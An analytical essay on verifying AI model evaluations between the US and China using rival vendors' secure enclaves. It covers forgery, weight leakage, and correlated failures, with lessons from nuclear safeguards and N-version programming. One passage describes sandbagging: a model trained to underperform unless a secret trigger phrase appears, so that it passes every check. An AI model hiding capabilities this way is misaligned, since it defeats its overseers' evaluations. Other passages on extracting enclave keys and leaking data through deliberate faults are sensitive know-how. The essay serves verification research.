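A vendor's keys give one kind of control over a chip, and custody gives another. The four combinations leave the two governments with different ways to cheat:

| Chip | Custody | How an American agency could fake a 140 | How a Chinese agency could fake a 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | Vendor's keys or firmware, or physical attack | Remote attack only |
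| American | Chinese | Vendor's keys or firmware | Physical attack |
| Chinese | American | Physical attack | Vendor's keys or firmware |
| Chinese | Chinese | Remote attack only | Vendor's keys or firmware, or physical attack |

If both machines are in the American laboratory with no Chinese guards present, the American agency could forge a match with one successful physical attack on the Chinese chip, because it already controls the American enclave through its vendor. China could then trust a match only as far as it trusted its chip to resist attack by people who have physical possession of it.

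Present enclaves may not meet this requirement. According to Gloria Z, chipmakers first designed them to keep out hostile software, and cloud companies rely on cameras and locked cages to deter employees with physical access. Under a treaty, the audited party would control those physical safeguards. Gloria Z says that in that setting, extracting keys with a device inserted on the memory bus is "relatively low-hanging fruit". An agency that had the Chinese chip's signing key could forge a report on any computer.

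The agency wouldn't need to experiment on the machine in the laboratory, either. Cankaya warns that attackers can practice in secret on replicas, then use only methods that have proved reliable. They could also extract a key from another chip of the same model and sign reports with it. China can block this second method by recording the identity of the chip it sends and accepting reports only from that chip.

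If the test moved to China, a Chinese agency would instead have physical access to the American chip, and the weights would sit inside a Chinese enclave in China, which an American laboratory would be unlikely to accept. Keeping each machine in its maker's country would protect best against forgery, because the American agency would then have to break into the Chinese enclave remotely. This arrangement would make China most confident in the score, but it would also send the weights to China and expose the laboratory's secrets most.

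A jointly guarded room at the laboratory is the natural compromise. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch and how the cables run, with random inspections of the components. Inspectors would come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other. Cankaya doubts that seals and cameras alone will stop a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. A single test is easier to guard than a data centre, though. China's guards could bring in the Chinese machine, stay beside it for the few days of the test, and then watch both sides destroy it.

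A third country could host the test instead. Switzerland, for example, controls neither vendor, so its government would have to physically compromise two chips to forge a match on its own. With help from Washington or Beijing, it would have to compromise only one, and both would have reason to pressure it. The weights would also have to leave the United States. A neutral site makes more sense for a permanent facility that tests models from many countries. Cankaya leaves open whether to build a few shared facilities or one in every data centre. Shared facilities require a secure way to move the data, while separate ones keep sensitive data in the building but create more places where it could leak.

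### Would a third enclave help?

If a third bloc also made a suitable enclave, the parties could demand that all three reports match, or accept any two that do. In general, if a result needs $k$ matching reports out of $n$, where $k$ is a majority, a forger has to break $k$ enclaves and a saboteur has to break $n - k + 1$. The last column below assumes that each machine works properly 99 percent of the time and fails independently of the others.

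| Rule | Enclaves to break to forge a result | Enclaves to break to block one | Is one sound enclave enough to stop a false score? | Tests that give a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 2 | 1 | Yes | 98.0% |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 | Yes | 97.0% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | No | 99.97% |

Accepting a result when any two of three enclaves match is the most reliable rule, and it removes each government's veto. But it protects China less than the plain two-vendor check does. With only two enclaves, a sound Chinese enclave can always block a false 140. If a third is added, the American and third-bloc enclaves could get the false score accepted without the Chinese one, so China would have to trust the third bloc too. The United States would face the same problem with a false 300.

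Requiring three matching reports keeps that protection but also gives the third bloc a veto. Cankaya's auditing environment uses this rule. A mixed rule might suit the laboratory's test better. The parties would accept a score only if the American and Chinese enclaves matched, so the third bloc could neither force a result through nor block one. If the two didn't match, the parties would use the third enclave to work out what went wrong.

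Aarne and Petrie note that countries with no enclave of their own can also draw conclusions from a match if they trust the blocs not to collude. Brazil, for example, would not need to decide whether Washington or Beijing was more honest. But it would also have to believe that neither had compromised the other's chip, so it would need to know who guarded the room. Collusion is plausible, because two governments that lead the world in AI might both prefer to approve each other's models without proper checks and keep smaller countries from complaining. A country that feared this would want its own enclave and the three-of-three rule.

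### What a match leaves open

Even if both enclaves are sound, the match shows only that a particular file of weights got 140 questions right on a particular test. The test may be a poor one, and running it on a second vendor's chip doesn't improve it. Baker and colleagues stress that a technical rule, such as a maximum score, may not capture the policy goal behind it, and that this calls for separate analysis. For example, a model that fails a written exam on pathogens might still help a terrorist who gives it a search engine and several days.

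A match also does not show that the laboratory has no other model. Baker and colleagues build on a distinction that nuclear inspectors make between a declaration that is correct and one that is complete. A match helps show that a declaration is correct, but it is harder to show that it is complete. Gloria Z observes that a machine running an approved model in one enclave could start a second enclave with a different model inside, and neither enclave would have any information about the other. She estimates that a data centre with 10,000 accelerators could reach the strict training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 100 days by diverting only 1 percent of its computing power in this way.

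The laboratory could also train the model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It might train a model that can answer 300 of the questions to answer biology questions incorrectly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. China's questions would not contain the phrase. Both enclaves would compute the same wrong answers and accurately report a score of 140. The hash of the weights would match the laboratory's commitment, because the committed weights already contain the deception. The laboratory could ship the same file to customers and pass every check that the deployed model is the tested one.

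Adding enclaves would not expose this. The parties would need a better test program. For example, the program could briefly train the model on similar questions inside the enclave, to bring out knowledge that the laboratory taught it to hide, and then repeat the exam. But training involves far more arithmetic than answering questions, so matching results would be harder to get.

### Reading a mismatch

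Suppose the American enclave reports 140 and the Chinese one reports 300. An American agency may have doctored the American chip to hide a violation, or a Chinese agency may have doctored the Chinese chip to keep a lawful model off the market. The mismatch doesn't show which happened, because either would produce the same pair of attestations.

Taking the chips apart would settle the matter if inspectors found a backdoor, but they would learn little if they found none. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

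The size of the gap between the two scores is better evidence than the mismatch alone. Different chips round numbers differently, which can change a model's answer when its top two choices are almost tied. That could explain scores of 140 and 141, but could hardly explain a gap of 160 questions. A cheater could blame rounding only if the true score was close to the limit of 200, for example by changing a 201 to a 199. The parties could therefore agree in advance that any score within a few points of 200 requires a second test with new questions.

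Hardware faults are a poor explanation for repeated mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, such as those caused by cosmic rays. One puts the rate at up to one error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other at up to thirty. At the higher rate, a test that used 1,000 devices for 15 hours would have an error in about one of every 2,200 runs, and many of those errors would not change the score. If a government blamed cosmic rays for two mismatches in a row, it would be claiming a coincidence with a probability of about one in five million.

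### Ten false alarms for every cheat

Even rare honest mismatches become a problem when the check is routine. Suppose the two governments extend it from one laboratory's test to everyday monitoring and compare 10,000 results a year. If 0.1 percent of honest comparisons end in a mismatch, they will get about ten false alarms. If they also catch one real cheat, there are 11 alarms in all, and the chance that any given alarm is the cheat is

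$\dfrac{c}{c + fN} = \dfrac{1}{1 + 0.001 \times 10{,}000} = \dfrac{1}{11}$

where $c$ is the number of cheats caught, $f$ the rate of honest mismatches and $N$ the number of comparisons. An official who accused the other side after every alarm would be wrong ten times out of eleven. If engineers could cut the honest rate to 0.001 percent, there would be a false alarm only once in ten years, and the same official would be right ten times out of eleven. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. At 0.1 percent, a million comparisons would produce 1,000 false alarms daily.

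False alarms also weaken deterrence. Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, a concept from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, which here means a state that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a state is deterred when $pL > G$, where $p$ is the chance of detection, $L$ the loss from exposure and $G$ the gain from cheating. But a mismatch exposes a cheating state only if other governments believe it cheated. If they believe this with probability $a$, the condition becomes $paL > G$. Suppose the gain from cheating is 10, the loss from exposure is 50 and the check catches nine cheats in ten. If other governments always believe the alarm, the expected loss is 45, which is enough to deter the state. If the state can pass off ten alarms in eleven as malfunctions, the expected loss falls to about 4, which is less than the gain and no longer deters it.

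Treating every bug as a deliberate violation is dangerous too. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier did this, and cites the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a case where ambiguous technical evidence led to escalation.

### How many retries?

Rerunning the comparison after a mismatch works well only if honest mismatches are random. In that case, the chance of two in a row is one in a million, so 10,000 comparisons a year would produce a repeated false alarm only once a century. But rounding differences are often not random. The same two chips given the same inputs may disagree in the same way every time, so rerunning the comparison may not help.

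A cheat can also exploit retries. It could make the American chip report a false score, then the true one when the parties reran the test. The mismatch would look like a glitch, and the cheat could wait for a better opportunity. The parties should therefore record every mismatch, including those that a retry resolved, and agree on how many they will tolerate.

Nuclear inspectors routinely set such limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary explains that inspectors choose in advance how often their statistics may wrongly suggest that material is missing, usually 5 percent of the time or less. If the two governments expected ten mismatches a year even when nobody cheated, and wanted to meet the same standard, they would start an investigation at the sixteenth mismatch in a year.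 Without cheating, chance alone would produce that many in just under one year in twenty.

Such a budget can still miss cheating, since three deliberate mismatches on top of the usual ten would trigger an investigation only about a fifth of the time. The budget also has to limit leaks. Cankaya notes that a malicious device can pass one bit to the verifier by deliberately causing a fault. A device that could choose when to fail could leak more. Five faults placed anywhere among 10,000 comparisons can encode nearly 60 bits, almost half of a typical 128-bit encryption key.

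### From a retry to an accusation

Published proposals give little detail on what should happen once retries run out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, goes only as far as detecting a violation and does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Cankaya requires a procedure that always ends by attributing a mismatch to error or to malice, but leaves its design for later.

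The fullest outline comes from Baker and colleagues, who list steps that a verifier could take after any ambiguous finding. For the laboratory's test, with scores of 140 and 300, they might look like this:

1. Engineers from both sides meet in a standing commission to look for an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that found such commissions helpful.
2. The parties repeat the test on the same machines, and then on spare machines that they draw at random from a sealed stock.
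3. Each enclave discloses more, starting with which of the 1,000 questions the model got right. If that isn't enough, a few people from the laboratory, and eventually Chinese inspectors, look at the data directly.
4. The model stays off the market while the investigation continues. In an extreme case the verifier could demand that the laboratory switch off some or all of its computing clusters.
5. The other parties impose a partial penalty even without proof, so that no government can assemble a serious violation out of many doubtful incidents.

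The spare machines in the second step would reveal a defect in one particular chip, but not a backdoor that a vendor had built into every chip of that model, because the spares would repeat the false score. The parties would then need a third run on different hardware. If an enclave from a third bloc reported 140, suspicion would fall on the Chinese chip, but Beijing could reply that the third bloc was helping Washington. The third result would persuade only those who trust the hardware's maker, so the parties should choose that hardware before any dispute, when neither knows whom it will favour.

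A zero-knowledge proof could break the tie without a third vendor. The laboratory would have to prove the model's answers only to the questions that the third step has shown to be in dispute. At zkLLM's speed for a 13-billion-parameter model, proving 160 answers would take about a day and a half on one graphics processor, and a random sample of ten would take just over two hours. The proof would only approximate the chip's rounding, which would matter if the dispute were over a single question but hardly matters when one enclave has got 160 answers wrong.

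### The nuclear inspectors' two devices

The IAEA has long used a rule much like the match rule. Its inspectors cannot constantly watch every container of plutonium, so they leave seals and cameras, a practice called containment and surveillance. Where re-measuring the material would be difficult, they normally use a dual system. The IAEA's 2001 glossary defines this as a system in which two devices cover each plausible way of removing the material. The devices must work independently and be "not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". A seal and a camera would qualify, as would two different types of seal, but two identical seals presumably would not, because anyone who learned to open one could open the other.

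Inspectors who use a seal and a camera together accept the result only if both devices worked as specified, both sets of data support the operator's declaration, and neither device shows signs of tampering. This rule is stricter than checking whether two scores match. An inspector who found scratches on the seal would reject the result even if the camera had recorded nothing unusual. The enclave check could use the same rule. If guards found marks on the Chinese machine's casing, the parties would discard its report even if it matched the American one.

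The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives dual systems the same purpose as before, but its shorter entry no longer mentions tampering that affects both systems. The glossary also covers equipment the agency shares with a state or plant operator, under written arrangements that protect the independence of the agency's conclusions. A jointly guarded room would need similar arrangements.

The precedent is weaker in two respects. The IAEA chooses and reads both devices itself, so it never has to resolve a dispute between one rival's seal and the other's camera. It can also settle doubts without relying on the devices. Both editions of the glossary say that an anomaly does not necessarily mean that material is missing, and that inspectors ultimately resolve it by verifying the material itself. They can open the container and measure the plutonium. By contrast, the parties can only learn the score of the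 laboratory's weights by running them on somebody's chip. They can at least make sure that the weights are still there by keeping an encrypted copy under joint seal at the laboratory and checking it against the published hash before repeating the test.

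## Does running on a rival's chip put the model's secrets at risk?

A second enclave makes a false score harder to forge but makes the model's weights easier to steal. A forger has to break both enclaves. A thief has to break only one, because each holds a full copy of the weights. If an attacker can break any given enclave with probability $p$, and the two attempts are independent, then

$P_{\text{forgery}} = p^2, \qquad P_{\text{leak}} = 1 - (1 - p)^2$

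At $p$ = 5 percent, the chance of a forgery is 0.25 percent and the chance of a leak is 9.75 percent. With a single enclave, both would be 5 percent. Adding the second enclave therefore lowers the risk of forgery by 4.75 percentage points and raises the risk of a leak by the same amount. The two changes are equal for any $p$, at $p(1-p)$. Requiring a third enclave to match would cut the risk of forgery to about 0.01 percent and raise the risk of a leak to 14 percent.

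A leak is also harder to repair than a doubtful score, because the parties can repeat a test but the laboratory can't recall stolen weights. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya writes that there is practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier. Deterrence also works less well against leaks, because a state caught copying a model still has the copy.

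The Chinese enclave is less secure than the 5 percent figure suggests. A Chinese agency that controls the vendor may not need to break the enclave, since the chip could contain a hidden way to read its memory. The agency could also use the vendor's master key to pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave, and the laboratory would then encrypt its weights so that this computer could decrypt them. As Gloria Z puts it, "you can't have privacy without integrity". The laboratory should therefore assume that the Chinese machine can read everything it receives. The risk then depends on whether the machine can get any of that data to Beijing.

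China has a milder version of the same problem, because its test questions enter an American enclave. If the questions leaked, China could not reuse them, but it could write new ones.

### Keeping the weights in the room

The first defence is to keep the Chinese machine in the laboratory's guarded room, inside an air gap, with no connection to any outside network except the few links the parties have agreed on. Cankaya also says that confidential data should not leave the facility even if it is encrypted. A malicious machine would then have three ways to get the weights out. It could hide them in its permitted messages, send them through the walls using a physical signal such as radio or sound, or rely on a guard or inspector to carry them.

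The laboratory owns the building, so it can shield the room, install its own sensors and search people as they leave. China has to send its questions and random numbers to the machine, but the laboratory can make that link one-way. In Cankaya's design for such a link, the sending end has no receiver and the receiving end has no laser. A splitter on the fibre lets the laboratory confirm that no light comes back.

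The machine still holds the weights when the test is over. For a single test, the simplest solution is to destroy it. For a permanent facility, Cankaya describes a way to prove that a machine has been wiped. One party fills all of the memory with random data, then asks the machine to return randomly chosen pieces of it by a deadline. If the machine had kept anything else, it would have no room for all the random data. Filling the working memory of a whole pod of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling the solid-state drives would take hours. The proof works only if the laboratory knows how much memory the machine has. A Chinese vendor could build in more than it declared, and Cankaya also lists leftover capacity in flash storage as an open question. So the laboratory shouldn't send the machine back, even after a wipe.

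### Letting out only the score

A score between 0 and 1,000 carries at most 10 bits of information, and a "pass" or "fail" carries one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Even if a corrupt program could choose every score freely, it would need 800 billion tests to send the whole model.

Slow links help for the same reason. Gloria Z observes that a cable's bandwidth physically limits how much data anyone can take out through it, even if every security protocol fails. At 1,000 bits a second, copying out the trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years.

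Neither limit protects a short secret such as a 256-bit encryption key, which would pass through the same cable in a quarter of a second. If China already had an encrypted copy of the weights, it would need only the key, which is a good reason for Cankaya's rule against letting even encrypted data leave.

Nuclear inspectors have worked with tight output limits before. Cankaya cites CIVET, which analyses radiation readings from a warhead but shows inspectors only a go or no-go result, because the readings would reveal the warhead's design. CIVET runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect, but such hardware could not run a large AI model. A closer match is *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol in which a language model reads a company's private files and answers an auditor's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals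 at most two bits. The protocol relies on enclaves, so it would need the same precautions if one side distrusted the chip.

The laboratory also has to check that the Chinese machine sends only the score. It knows what the message should contain because the American enclave has computed the same score. It can use the splitters and gateway from the auditing environment to compare the message with the American score and to re-time the message. In the network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the Chinese processor doesn't send timestamps, because nobody could verify their last digits. Instead, each side records the arrival time itself.

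Devices that clean up traffic in this way are called active wardens. Researchers at Rice University built a fast one, NetWarden, from a programmable network switch. A treaty would probably need one hardwired into a purpose-built circuit, and Cankaya knows of none. That matters for monitoring a whole data centre, but for one test, an official could read the score off a screen and write it down.

Cleaning up a message doesn't help if its format is too loose. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to the rules of the agreement, which would have to limit any content that the laboratory can't recompute. One example is the signed attestations in the laboratory's test, which are much longer than a score and which the laboratory can't predict bit for bit. Chinese inspectors could check them inside the room, on a Chinese computer that also stays there, so that only the score leaves. But other governments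 could then no longer examine the attestations themselves.

### Limiting faults and investigations

The limit on mismatches must also account for the small leaks that deliberate faults can cause. In the laboratory's test, the parties could allow three reruns and then stop, which would keep such leaks to a few bits. The limit is harder to set for continuous monitoring, and Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from technical failures and retries would be acceptable.

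Investigating a mismatch is a bigger risk, because the parties might want each enclave to disclose which of the 1,000 questions the model got right. Each list could carry up to 1,000 bits, enough to leak several encryption keys, and the laboratory can't check the Chinese list against the American one because the two results already differ. A Chinese agency could even cause a mismatch to get the longer disclosure. Inspectors should therefore read the lists inside the room and take out only their conclusion. Cankaya similarly suggests that, in a dispute, the environment release only the hashes of the data in question.

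### Signal's three enclaves

So far each enclave has held a complete copy of the weights. Cryptographers can instead split a secret so that no single enclave has it. To share a number $w$ between two machines, the laboratory picks a random number $r$, gives $r$ to one machine and gives the other

$w - r \pmod{M}$

where $M$ is a large fixed number. Each share on its own looks completely random. Anyone who has both can add them to recover $w$.

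Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, applied this idea in Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), which lets people who lose their phones recover an encryption key with a PIN. Connell, Fang and colleagues describe the system in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*. SVR3 distributes the secret among Intel SGX enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP enclaves in Google's and Nitro enclaves in Amazon's. An attacker has to break all three to extract it, as Signal also states in its documentation for the code. If each had a 5 percent chance of being broken, independently of the others, the chance that all three are broken would be about one in 8,000.

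A PIN is short enough to guess, so each enclave also deletes its share after a limited number of attempts. An attacker who controls two of the enclaves still gets only as many guesses as the third allows.

The drawback is that a user can recover a key only if all three work. Signal accepts this and says it would rather lose a secret forever than risk leaking it. The loss is usually harmless because most users still have the key on their phones and can make a new backup. An AI laboratory would be in the same position because it keeps its own copy of the weights.

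Connell and colleagues reported that SVR3's servers cost $0.0025 per user per year and that recovering a key took 365 milliseconds. They had released part of the system to millions of users when they published. In January 2025 Signal removed a deprecated field for SVR3 credentials from its server code, so the system may no longer be in use.

This is not a full precedent for rival states, because Intel, AMD and Amazon are all American. Connell and colleagues argue that vendors patch most flaws quickly, so an attacker would struggle to find one in all three products before users replace their keys. That argument is good when the attacker is a hacker, but much weaker when it is a government that could pressure all three companies at once.

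### Why a model is harder to split than a key

SVR3 needs only about 256 bytes of memory per user, according to a talk by Connell (2024). The enclaves store the secret and take part in a short calculation when somebody asks for it, and the user's own phone puts the key back together. A model's weights take up perhaps a trillion bytes, and the test has to multiply them by other numbers repeatedly. If the American and Chinese enclaves each stored one share of the weights and then combined the shares to run the test, the machine that combined them would hold all the weights, which is the risk that splitting them was meant to avoid.

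The two enclaves would have to compute on the shares without ever combining them, which is called multi-party computation. Suppose a weight $w$ is the sum of shares $w_A$ and $w_C$, and the number it multiplies, $h$, is the sum of $h_A$ and $h_C$. Then

$wh = w_A h_A + w_A h_C + w_C h_A + w_C h_C$

The American enclave can compute the first term and the Chinese enclave the last. Each of the middle terms needs one number from each machine, so the enclaves have to exchange disguised versions of their shares. Language models also use functions such as exponentials, each of which takes many more exchanges than a multiplication.

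Splitting also changes what the second enclave is for. When the two work together on one run, there is no second result to compare, and in a basic protocol either machine can spoil the answer by using a wrong share. More elaborate protocols attach a secret check to each share so that an honest machine notices the error and stops. With a 5 percent chance of breaking each enclave, the risks are:

| Arrangement | False score | Stolen weights |
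|---|---|---|
| One enclave | 5% | 5% |
| Two full copies, scores must match | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Weights split, basic protocol | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Weights split, with checks on the shares | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The last arrangement looks best. A Chinese agency that could read the whole Chinese enclave would see only random numbers and would still have to break the American enclave to recover the weights.

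It is also very slow. In 2023, Dong, Lu and colleagues reported that their system, PUMA, took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. An ordinary graphics processor runs a model of that size tens of thousands of times faster. At PUMA's speed, a thousand one-token answers would take about three and a half days, and frontier models are far larger. PUMA also assumes that three servers all follow the protocol and do not share data with one another, which two rival states could not take for granted. Protocols that tolerate cheating need more computation. Newer systems that use graphics processors are faster, but none makes it practical to test a frontier model this way. Gloria Z reports a consensus that enclaves are also more practical for running models privately than fully homomorphic encryption, which lets one machine compute on data it cannot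 decrypt.

Splitting the decryption key could still protect a stored model between tests. If a neutral country kept an encrypted copy of the weights for later inspection, the laboratory could divide the key between an American and a Chinese enclave, so that neither government could decrypt them alone. The weights would be exposed to the Chinese chip only during a test, when the air gap and output limits would have to protect them.

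A zero-knowledge proof suits the test better than multi-party computation. The laboratory already has the weights and can run the model on its own machines, so no Chinese device needs to hold them in any form. The proof is probably faster as well. Using multi-party computation, PUMA would need about a week to generate as many tokens as zkLLM can cover with a zero-knowledge proof in minutes, even though zkLLM's model was nearly twice the size.

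## Do separately designed systems fail separately?

If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking each enclave, multiplying the two risks gives a 0.25 percent chance of breaking both. This assumes the failures are independent, meaning that a failure in the American enclave doesn't change the chance of a failure in the Chinese one. Software engineers once made the same assumption about programs for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and two of them tested it in the 1980s.

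### One specification, several programs

Engineers had long guarded against hardware faults by installing three copies of a part and taking a majority vote. Copying doesn't help against a design mistake, because every copy contains it. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, traces the software remedy, N-version programming, to a 1977 paper by Avizienis and Chen. Separate teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other. The programs run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer.

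If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two programs will both fail on one input in a million. Some proponents concluded that each version would need less testing. One suggested that buyers could get programs by mail order from hobbyists.

By the mid-1980s, some critical systems ran pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. A railway control system around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned its signals red if its two programs gave different results. Both systems worked much like the match rule, because they acted only on results that the two programs shared and otherwise defaulted to a safe action.

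### Twenty-seven programs, a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes on hard problems even when they work alone. Earlier experiments had either assumed that mistakes were independent or been unsuitable for testing whether they were. Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test this and reported it in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

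Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read radar data, decide whether an incoming object was a threat, and if so launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email. They accepted a program only after it got 200 random test cases right. They drew a different 200 for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove the same mistake from all of them.

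They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, using 15 computers on and off between May and September 1984. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no results per input, and it failed on that input if any result differed from that of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates from the individual failure rates that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

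Voting still helped a good deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 700 inputs in a million for one program and 40 in a million for three programs that vote, about an 18-fold reduction. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have been wrong on only about 1.5 inputs in a million, a reduction of more than 400-fold.

### Why the programs failed together

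Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to faults in the code. Sometimes programmers had made equivalent logical errors, because parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases the errors looked quite different, yet the programs still failed on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that special cases can cause trouble in several parts of a solution at once. They doubted that minor changes in how the programmers worked would make much difference.

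A later NASA experiment contains a clear example of the second pattern. Twenty teams wrote software for an aircraft navigation unit with sensors on four faces. Each program looked for a faulty face by comparing the faces in pairs, for six comparisons in total. One bad face should cause the three comparisons that involve it to fail. Occasionally, though, four failed, and *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) reports that five of the 20 programs mishandled this case. One program treated four, five and six failed comparisons alike and declared the whole unit broken. Another counted each failed comparison once for each face, which gave a total of eight, and its programmers had not considered any total above six. A third looked at the first failed comparison it found on face A and ignored faults that didn't involve it. These mistakes were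 different enough that an inspector comparing the programs might have called them diverse, even though they all occurred in the same case.

Comparing two chip designs can't establish that the chips fail independently. Finding shared circuits or code would show that they can fail together, but they might still do so even if the comparison finds neither.

Bishop describes another cause, called error masking. Suppose a program outputs "yes" if any of several conditions holds. A mistake in one condition can affect the output only when all the others are false, because otherwise the output is "yes" anyway. An unrelated mistake in a second program is hidden on the same inputs, so the two programs tend to fail together. If the correct output is "no" with probability $P_0$, masking makes joint failures about $1/P_0$ times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently. If the correct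 output is "no" for one input in 50, the programs would fail together about 50 times as often.

The interceptor program contains many such conditions, so Bishop thinks it may have been close to a worst case, in which masking alone could raise joint failures tenfold or a hundredfold. The laboratory's test could have a similar problem if the enclaves reported only "pass" or "fail". An error of three questions would stay hidden for a model that truly scored 140, but could change the verdict on either chip for one that truly scored 201. Small errors on both chips could then change the verdicts on the same models.

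### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) objected that the experiment measured "casual" programming by students, with no proper development method and too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 that their programs were better than those in UCLA's published experiments, one of which had an average failure rate of 27 percent, though they allowed that its test inputs may have been unusually hard. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that person's program had faults that coincided with those of a student who had none. Every correlated failure involved programs from both universities, so talk among classmates can't explain the result.

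The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA experiment, in which the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so this count doesn't show whether the programs fail independently. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independent failures. The NASA team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, did test its 20 programs and also rejected independence.

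Another complaint was that the six-page interceptor specification left little room for diversity, while UCLA's was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson said that the longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger arguments in these exchanges, but one objection applies more strongly to the enclave check than it did to missiles. Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that a system of several versions gives a wrong result only if the versions make *similar* errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson counted any simultaneous failure of a majority of versions, because a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is reasonable for an aircraft in flight, but under the match rule only identical errors lead to a false result, so some of the coincident failures in these experiments would have been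 harmless.

Later work also supports the critics' view that better methods reduce shared faults. Bishop reports that the University of Iowa and Rockwell used a stricter version of UCLA's method in a flight-control experiment, and no fault appeared in more than two of the 12 programs. Eleven of the 12 had no known faults after a second round of acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that failures were not independent for their problem and that engineers should not assume independence elsewhere without evidence.

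### A formula for failing together

For any two systems with failure probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both fail is

$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \text{Cov}, \qquad \text{Cov} = \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$

The covariance measures how much the two enclaves tend to fail together. The correlation $\rho$ puts this on a fixed scale, where 0 means no such tendency and 1 means that two equally reliable systems always fail together. With $p$ = 5 percent for each enclave and a correlation of 0.3, the covariance is $0.3 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$, or about 1.4 percent. Adding the 0.25 percent chance of a joint failure under independence gives about 1.7 percent. That is nearly seven times the independent figure, but about a third of the risk from one enclave.

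The same correction applies to theft. The chance that an attacker breaks at least one of the two enclaves is $p_1 + p_2$ minus the chance of breaking both, so correlation makes a leak slightly less likely:

| Correlation | Both enclaves broken (false score possible) | At least one broken (weights exposed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

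Making each enclave more secure does not remove the problem. If $p$ fell to one in 1,000 and the correlation $\rho$ were only 0.02, the formula would give about 21 joint failures in a million, compared with one in a million if failures were independent. When $p$ is much smaller than $\rho$, the joint risk is roughly $\rho p$, so halving $p$ halves the joint risk, whereas under independence it would fall to a quarter.

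Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model that explains where the correlation comes from. As Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, present it, each input $x$ has a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the probability that a newly written program will fail on it. Suppose two teams work in perfect isolation but in similar ways. On any one input their failures are independent, so both programs fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over a random input $X$ gives

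$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\theta(X)]$

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So isolated teams that work in the same way should expect more joint failures than they would calculate by multiplying their systems' failure rates.

For example, suppose one input in ten is hard and each program has a 41 percent chance of failing on it, while the chance on the rest is 1 percent. Each program then fails on 5 percent of inputs overall. Both fail on 16.8 percent of hard inputs and 0.01 percent of easy ones, or 1.7 percent of all inputs. A correlation of 0.3 gives the same result, although neither team has seen the other's work.

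Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that work in deliberately different ways. Each method then has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$:

$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A p_B + \mathrm{Cov}[\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)]$

This covariance can be negative. In the example, suppose a different tenth of inputs is hard for the second method. The chance that both methods fail drops to 0.09 percent, compared with the 0.25 percent from multiplication. It can even be zero, if every input that one method can fail on is safe with the other.

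Faults in separately written programs can be negatively correlated. Bishop describes faults in reactor protection programs written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. In some pairs of faults, one could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two programs could never be wrong together. Other pairs were strongly positively correlated, mostly because the specification was ambiguous or incomplete.

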